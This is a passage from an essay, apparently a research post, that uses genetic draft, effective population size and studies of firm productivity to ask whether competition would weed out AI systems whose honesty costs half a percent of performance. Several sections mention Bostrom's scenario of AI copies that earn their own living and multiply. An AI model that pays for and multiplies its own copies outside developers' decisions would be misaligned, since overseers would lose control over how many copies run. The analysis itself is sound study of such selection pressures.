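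When competitors share a benchmark, adding more of them may not correct its errors. Suppose a trait lowers true performance by 0.5 points, and all the error in a 500-question test comes from the choice of questions. If every developer writes its own test, about 40% of them will prefer the variant with the trait. If they all use the same 500 questions, there is a 40% chance that they will all prefer it, however many developers there are.

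### Genetic draft

Biologists have a related explanation for why large populations are less efficient than expected for their size. Genes don't compete separately because they share chromosomes with other genes. When a very useful mutation spreads, it carries its neighbours with it, including slightly harmful ones. Which neighbours spread is a matter of chance, since the mutation first appears in one individual. In *Genetic drift in an infinite population. The pseudohitchhiking model*, Gillespie (2000) showed that this produces random changes resembling ordinary drift, and he named the effect *genetic draft*.

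Genetic drift weakens as a population grows, but genetic draft does not necessarily do so. A larger population produces more useful mutations, and each one that spreads carries along whichever variants happen to be near it on the chromosome. *Similar rates of protein adaptation in Drosophila miranda and D. melanogaster* reports that in some of Gillespie's simulations, slightly harmful mutations linked to useful ones spread faster in larger populations.

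In a large population, adding competitors doesn't change how often a breakthrough carries the trait to every system. Suppose half of all AI systems have a trait that lowers growth by 0.5% per round, and a breakthrough that adds 10% is equally likely to occur in any system. The net advantage is 10% in a system without the trait and 9.5% in a system with it. A system with advantage s has about a 2s chance of taking over, whatever the number of competitors, so the breakthrough succeeds 95% as often when it occurs alongside the trait. The trait therefore ends up in every system in 0.095 / 0.195, or about 49%, of successful breakthroughs. Ordinary selection continues between breakthroughs, but if they come every 20 rounds, the 0.5% disadvantage lowers the ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it by only about a tenth before the next one.

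Neher and Shraiman (2011), in *Genetic Draft and Quasi-Neutrality in Large Facultatively Sexual Populations*, simulated populations like those of HIV, which mostly copy themselves whole and only occasionally mix their genes. When mixing was rare compared with the spread of fitness in the population, mutations that affected fitness took over about as often as neutral ones, even when population size (N) times the size of the effect (s) was as high as 80. Kimura's formula would make a beneficial mutation of that strength 160 times as successful as a neutral one. For a half-percent effect, a product of 80 means 16,000 competitors. They found that the smallest effect selection could act on depended strongly on how often genes mixed but only weakly on population size. They also cite earlier simulations by McVean and Charlesworth, where interference among many weakly selected sites made preferred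 codons less common.

How much draft matters in nature is disputed, but it seems to weaken the effect of numbers without abolishing it. *Natural Selection Constrains Neutral Diversity across A Wide Range of Species* notes that recurrent sweeps can in theory remove any link between population size and neutral diversity. *Molecular Evolutionary Consequences of Island Colonization* found no sign of such an effect when comparing island and mainland species, and cites a survey of 40 species in which draft reduced genetic diversity by at most 73%. If diversity is proportional to effective population size, a 73% reduction would make 10,000 competitors act like 2,700, still far above the 200 at which a half-percent cost begins to matter. Galtier and Rousselle (2020) estimate that the power of drift differs at least 500-fold between animal species with large and small effective populations.

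In AI, the counterpart of mixing genes is copying one feature of a rival's system, such as a training method, without the rest. The easier this is, the weaker the draft. A trait entangled with the rest of a model is therefore more exposed to draft than a written honesty instruction, which a developer can delete while keeping everything else. Draft could spread a model that lacks the trait as easily as one that has it.

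### Which number counts for AI

Kimura's formula needs a value of N, and people could reasonably count several different things.

| What to count | Illustrative number | Trait's chance of taking over, compared with a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 6 | 97.5% |
| Candidate models | 100 | 58% |
| Independently run systems | 1,000 | 0.05% |
| Copies that multiply separately | 1 million | practically zero |

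Developers can be counted as the competitors because each one chooses a model's values once, for every copy. A bad release or a chip shortage also affects all the copies together. Only a handful of developers are at the frontier, and unequal market shares reduce the effective number further. For example, six companies with shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 5%, 5% and 5% are about as concentrated as 3.6 equal ones.

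However, putting N = 6 into the formula assumes a great deal of luck. In Kimura's model, each of six equal competitors has a 33% chance of leaving no successor after a single round. That might describe a long period in which companies fail or abandon their models, but not a week. If k equal developers typically see their market shares change by a proportion v per round through luck, the effective number for that round is about

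(k − 1) / v²

With six developers and typical changes of 20%, this is 125, so a half-percent cost per round is close to neutral. With changes of 5%, it is 2,000, and selection against the same cost is fairly strong. The answer therefore depends on the size of the changes as well as the number of developers, and the cost and the changes must be measured over the same length of round.

When selection happens inside a company, the competitors to count are the candidate models. A developer may compare a hundred versions before a release. If half of them are lean, a test with normal noise picks a lean one 71% of the time. But if the company trains all hundred to be honest, the number of versions has no effect on honesty.

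Copies are far more numerous than either. In Bostrom's scenario of minds that earn their own living and multiply, each copy has its own successes and failures, and with a million copies, a half-percent performance cost would be decisive. Copies of current models don't work this way, because developers and customers decide how many to run, and all copies of a model share its weights, price and reputation. If two variants have equal shares and shared luck typically changes their ratio by 5% in a round, it matters as much as individual luck would among 1,600 independent copies. If the typical change is 20%, the equivalent is 100 copies, and running another million copies changes neither figure.

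The number of customers arguably matters too, because millions of people have separate experiences with a system and can each decide to leave it. Their individual luck averages out, which makes a small performance loss more likely to affect revenue. But having more customers doesn't add competing systems, and when customers choose by the same leaderboard, its errors affect all of them and don't average out.

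The most defensible way to count competitors is to count the groups of systems that have separate luck and can gain or lose the trait separately. At the frontier, that number is much closer to the number of developers than to the number of copies. A half-percent cost could therefore be nearly neutral at the frontier if luck moves market shares by 20% or more each round. The number of competitors would rise sharply if thousands of firms trained or modified their own models and each chose its models' values. It would rise further if AI systems began to pay for their own copies, because each copy's earnings would then affect how many successors it had.

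## How closely do ordinary markets select on efficiency?

Firms have competed on cost for far longer than AI models have, and economists have detailed records of how much firms differ in efficiency. Some firms need twice the resources that others in the same country need to make the same product. If competition reliably removed small inefficiencies, they would need nearly the same amount.

### How far apart competitors are

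*Total factor productivity* is the amount a business produces from a given set of inputs, including labour, machinery and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviews a decade of research on why productivity varies so much between businesses. In a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio is over 5. A half-percent disadvantage would have to compound about 130 times to produce a gap as large as the American one.

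The gaps also last for years. In the studies Syverson cites, between 60% and 80% of a plant's lead or lag in one year typically carries over to the next. At those rates, the expected gap between plants that start at the 90th and 10th percentiles would take roughly 10 to 22 years to shrink to half a percent. Much of that shrinking probably comes from laggards improving and leaders slipping, which can happen even if no plant closes or loses customers. New differences keep appearing, so plants across the industry continue to differ widely.

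The productivity spread between firms in the same industry shows little sign of having narrowed. Conversable Economist's *the dispersion of high and low productivity firms within an industry* (2019) compares two sets of US labour productivity figures. In 1977, businesses at the 90th percentile were about four times as productive as those at the 10th. In the newer data, those at the 75th percentile are about 2.4 times as productive as those at the 25th. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, that corresponds to a ratio of about 5.3 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The two sets cover different industries and use different measures, so the apparent increase may not be real.

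Some of the spread comes from imperfect measurement. A firm whose workers are more skilled looks more efficient if economists count only the number of workers. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, adjusted for workers' schooling, experience and pay in eight Danish industries. The productivity ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles fell from 3.27 to 2.68, which removes about a sixth of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gap is far larger than half a percent.

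Syverson describes a simple model of how inefficient firms can survive in a competitive market. Each would-be producer pays an entry cost, discovers how productive it is, and then decides whether to operate. Firms below a productivity cut-off would lose money, so they leave. Those above it stay, including many that are much less productive than the leader, because the leader can't profitably serve the whole market. Its costs rise as it expands, or it has to lower its price to attract more customers.

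In this model, a half-percent loss of productivity closes only firms already within half a percent of the cut-off. If productivity has the spread that Syverson reports for American plants, and the weakest 5% of firms already can't cover their costs, the loss would close about one more firm in 500. The remaining firms would stay open at a slightly smaller size.

### Identical products and different prices

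One of the most consistent findings in Syverson's review is that more productive businesses are more likely to survive. But most studies measure output by revenue, because their data don't record physical quantities. A plant that charges high prices therefore looks productive even if it wastes materials.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this by studying industries where they could observe each plant's prices and quantities separately. They chose products that vary little between makers, such as ready-mixed concrete, sugar and block ice. A tonne of one plant's sugar is much like a tonne of another's, so plants' efficiency can be compared by the tonne. This wouldn't work for counting cars, because a plant that makes fewer cars may be making better ones.

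They distinguished two measures:

revenue productivity = physical productivity × price

Suppose two concrete plants use identical inputs. One makes 105 units and sells them for $0.95 each, while the other makes 100 units and sells them for $1 each. The first plant is 5% more efficient, but it looks slightly worse when measured by revenue, because it earns $99.75 and the second earns $100.

This pattern was common. Plants with higher physical productivity tended to charge less, while those with higher revenue productivity tended to charge more. Earlier studies had therefore mixed up efficiency and demand, two separate influences on survival, and underestimated both. Foster and colleagues separated them and found that both helped plants survive, but differences in demand mattered more. Markets selected for profitability, which depended only partly on efficiency.

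An honest AI system that used half a percent more compute would resemble a manufacturing plant with slightly lower physical productivity. If honesty also attracted customers, the extra demand could easily outweigh the higher cost. If customers didn't care about honesty, it would only raise costs, and the findings of Foster and colleagues suggest that this would put the system's owner at some disadvantage.

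Plants that make a uniform product still differ in productivity. Syverson notes that the differences are even larger when economists measure physical output instead of revenue. More efficient plants pass some of their advantage on to customers through lower prices, so revenue understates the differences in efficiency.

### Do efficient firms grow faster?

Selection can work against a firm that stays in business, because its market share shrinks if more efficient competitors grow faster. Bostrom describes how eudaemonic agents could lose in this way. Alchian and Friedman both expected profitable firms to expand at the expense of others, and economists have since tested this on tens of thousands of companies.

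Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, used the accounts of 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. They first divided each industry's rise in labour productivity into the part that came from firms improving internally and the part that came from jobs moving to more productive firms. Nearly all of it came from internal improvement. In the typical German industry, the movement of jobs between firms slightly lowered productivity.

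They then measured how much of the variation in firms' sales growth was associated with differences in productivity. The table gives the median across industries in each country.

| Country | Share of productivity growth from jobs moving between firms | Share of yearly sales growth variation explained by productivity | Same, using averages over several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10% | 19% | about 10% |
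| Germany | −1% | 18% | about 15% |
| United Kingdom | 6% | 14% | about 10% |
| United States | 9% | 15% | about 15% |

Even the 14 to 19% in the yearly figures comes almost entirely from *changes* in productivity. A firm that became more productive than it was the year before tended to sell more. Its productivity relative to its rivals explained almost none of the variation.

In the typical industry, a 1% rise in a firm's productivity went with about 0.2% more sales growth in the same year. If the higher productivity lasted, its effect on the next year's growth was close to zero. If we take these estimates at face value, a firm that removed a half-percent overhead would gain about 0.1% in sales once and then grow at the same rate as before. The compounding calculation, in which the lean variant gains a little ground every round, requires the level of efficiency to affect growth, and Dosi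 and colleagues found hardly any sign that it does.

Even the link between productivity changes and growth may only partly reflect selection on efficiency. Suppose a firm's sales rise by 10% because a competitor's factory burned down, and the existing staff handle the extra work. Output per worker rises along with sales, even though no customer rewarded the firm for being efficient. Dosi and colleagues argue that the likely errors in their method exaggerate the link, which would make selection even weaker. But errors in measuring productivity could also hide a real effect of productivity levels. And because their data don't show whether a firm closed or its accounts are just missing, the growth figures leave out selection through failure.

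The weak link may also reflect comparisons between firms that don't compete. Dosi and colleagues point out that a small Fiat doesn't compete with a Ferrari, so we shouldn't expect the more productive company to take the other's customers. Efficiency might matter much more within each part of the car market. They offer this as a conjecture because testing it would require data on individual products.

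In an earlier study of Italian and French manufacturers, relative productivity explained only about 3 to 5% of the variation in firms' growth. The study, *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, followed firms with at least 20 employees over about 15 years, mostly comparing them within narrower industries. The later estimates are higher partly because they also count a firm's average productivity over the period, which the earlier method ignored.

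Bottazzi and colleagues also found that more productive firms earned higher profits year after year, but that higher profits had little connection with faster growth. The owners may have taken the profits as dividends, preferred a small company, or had nowhere to expand. Efficient firms therefore made savings but mostly didn't use them to take market share from their rivals.

Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, found that growth among young American firms also depended on changes in relative productivity. Selection was stronger in services, low-technology industries and markets not dominated by a few firms. More productive newcomers were more likely to survive, but relative productivity and profitability together explained only a modest share of the variation in exits. Profitability had no significant effect of its own. This seems to conflict with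 the results for concrete and sugar, but the two studies measured different things. A young company can report a loss because it is investing heavily, whereas strong demand for a plant's concrete is a fairly direct advantage.

### How much of success is luck

If efficiency explains so little, some firms must succeed for other reasons, and luck is an obvious candidate. Whether a long run of success rules out luck depends on how luck works.

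Suppose 10,000 firms compete and each year's ranking is a fresh lottery. The chance that any of them stays in the top tenth for ten years running is about one in a million. But profits usually carry over from year to year. If a firm in the top tenth has a 70% chance of staying there the next year, for whatever reason, the expected number of ten-year winners is

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.7^9 ≈ 40

In this example, every firm in the top tenth has the same chance of staying there, so those 40 firms are no better than the others that started there. They would still look exceptional, and business writers could probably find something to admire in each of them.

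In 2012, Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed estimated how long a firm must excel before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. They simulated how American companies would have moved through the rankings from 1965 to 2008 if only a firm's current position affected its next one. More firms stayed near the top than the simulations predicted, so some differences between firms do last. But a firm must succeed for a long time before anyone can attribute its success to the firm itself, and a small advantage would rarely produce such a long run.

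The best results can be a worse sign of ability than merely good ones. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that this can happen when some performers depend more on luck than others, for instance because early success brings further success. Extreme results then come mostly from the performers who depend most on luck.

An invented example illustrates the effect. Suppose firms' abilities vary with a standard deviation of 1 point of profit. Half the firms are in steady businesses, where luck raises or lowers profit by about 0.5 points, and half are in volatile ones, where it does so by about 3. A firm with profit 2 points above average has an expected ability 0.78 points above average. For a firm with profit 4 points above average, expected ability is only 0.43 points above average, because steady businesses almost never produce such extreme results.

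Imitators may therefore learn less from copying the top firm than from copying the runners-up. If an AI model dominates the market after a lucky launch, its dominance is weak evidence that its traits are efficient.

### Are AI models like firms?

One could argue from these findings that plants needing nearly twice as many resources as their best competitors have survived in the market, so an AI system that needs 0.5% more should easily survive too.

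The argument is weaker than it looks, because inefficient firms often survive thanks to an advantage somewhere else. Wet concrete spoils if it travels far, so a wasteful plant can keep nearby customers. Other firms have long contracts, a trusted brand or a patent. This protection may be what allows them to be inefficient. Two variants of an AI model that differ only in one trait have the same brand, location and contracts, so nothing makes up for the performance lost to the trait unless the trait itself is useful.

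AI models also face fewer of the obstacles that keep efficient firms from taking over a market. A developer can copy a model's weights exactly, whereas a well-run factory can't simply duplicate its managers, habits and workforce in another town. Customers can sometimes change models by editing one line in an API call, although testing the replacement takes longer. In Syverson's economic model, inefficient producers survive because efficient ones can't serve everyone profitably. Inefficient AI models have much less of this protection if copying a model costs almost nothing.

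Every copy of an AI model needs chips to run on, so the available computing limits how many customers a developer can serve. When demand exceeds that limit, as Anthropic says it does, the customers that the leading developer can't serve go to its competitors, however efficient the leader is. Products also differ. One model may be better at coding and another at writing, much as Fiat and Ferrari serve different buyers.

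The closest AI equivalent to concrete or sugar is probably an open model that many companies host. The hosts are all supposed to run the same weights, and customers can choose by price and speed, though Gao and colleagues found that some hosts serve altered versions. Competition between hosts can't remove a trait that is in the weights, because every faithful copy has it. It would instead favor hosts with cheaper electricity or better software.

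Customers could remove the trait only by choosing between models that also differ in brand, price and ability. A developer could also remove it internally, by choosing between two variants before customers see either one. The data on firms have no close counterpart to that internal choice, because the studies compare whole businesses. A manager's choice between two nearly identical machines would be a closer comparison.

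### What the records can't show

These studies cannot identify firms with a half-percent disadvantage. Economists observe total productivity, which combines thousands of advantages and disadvantages, and their measurement errors are far larger than half a percent. Adjusting for worker quality alone cut the ratio between top and bottom productivity in the Danish industries by about 18%.

Economists have occasionally isolated one characteristic of firms, such as management quality. In work that Syverson describes, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen interviewed managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms and scored them on 18 practices, such as how they set targets and promoted staff. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the management score was associated with 3.2 to 7.5% higher productivity, and better-managed firms were more likely to survive. Firms facing stronger competition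 also had better management on average, which is some evidence that competition improves efficiency. But even the low end of that productivity range, 3.2%, is more than six times the half-percent performance loss, and the score combined 18 practices.

The size of the samples is a further limit. In the French data, firms' yearly growth rates have a standard deviation of around 20%. Suppose somebody could identify the firms with the half-percent cost, and the cost reduced their growth by a full half point a year. By the rule of 16 from A/B testing, detecting this would take

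n = 16 × (20 / 0.5)² = 25,600 yearly observations per group

A national database could supply that many. With one firm in each group, it would take 25,600 years.

But the measured relationship between productivity and growth implies a much smaller effect. Suppose the level of productivity explains 1% of the variation in growth, which is consistent with the near-zero figures that Dosi, Moschella and colleagues report. The logarithm of productivity has a standard deviation of about 0.5 among French firms, so the implied effect on growth of a 1% productivity advantage is

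√0.01 × 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.04%

A half-percent advantage would then add 0.02 percentage points of growth a year. Detecting a difference that small would take 16 million yearly observations per group. If the effect were real and constant, the ratio of high-cost to low-cost firms would halve about every 3,500 years. When all savings go into expansion, it halves every 139 rounds.

Even this estimate assumes that the effect of a productivity difference shrinks in proportion to its size, down to half a percent. Dosi and colleagues checked that a straight line fits the relationship reasonably well, partly by sorting firms into low, medium and high productivity groups. But firms within a group can differ by tens of percent. The results would be the same whether customers and investors ignored every difference below 5% or responded to every difference in proportion to its size.
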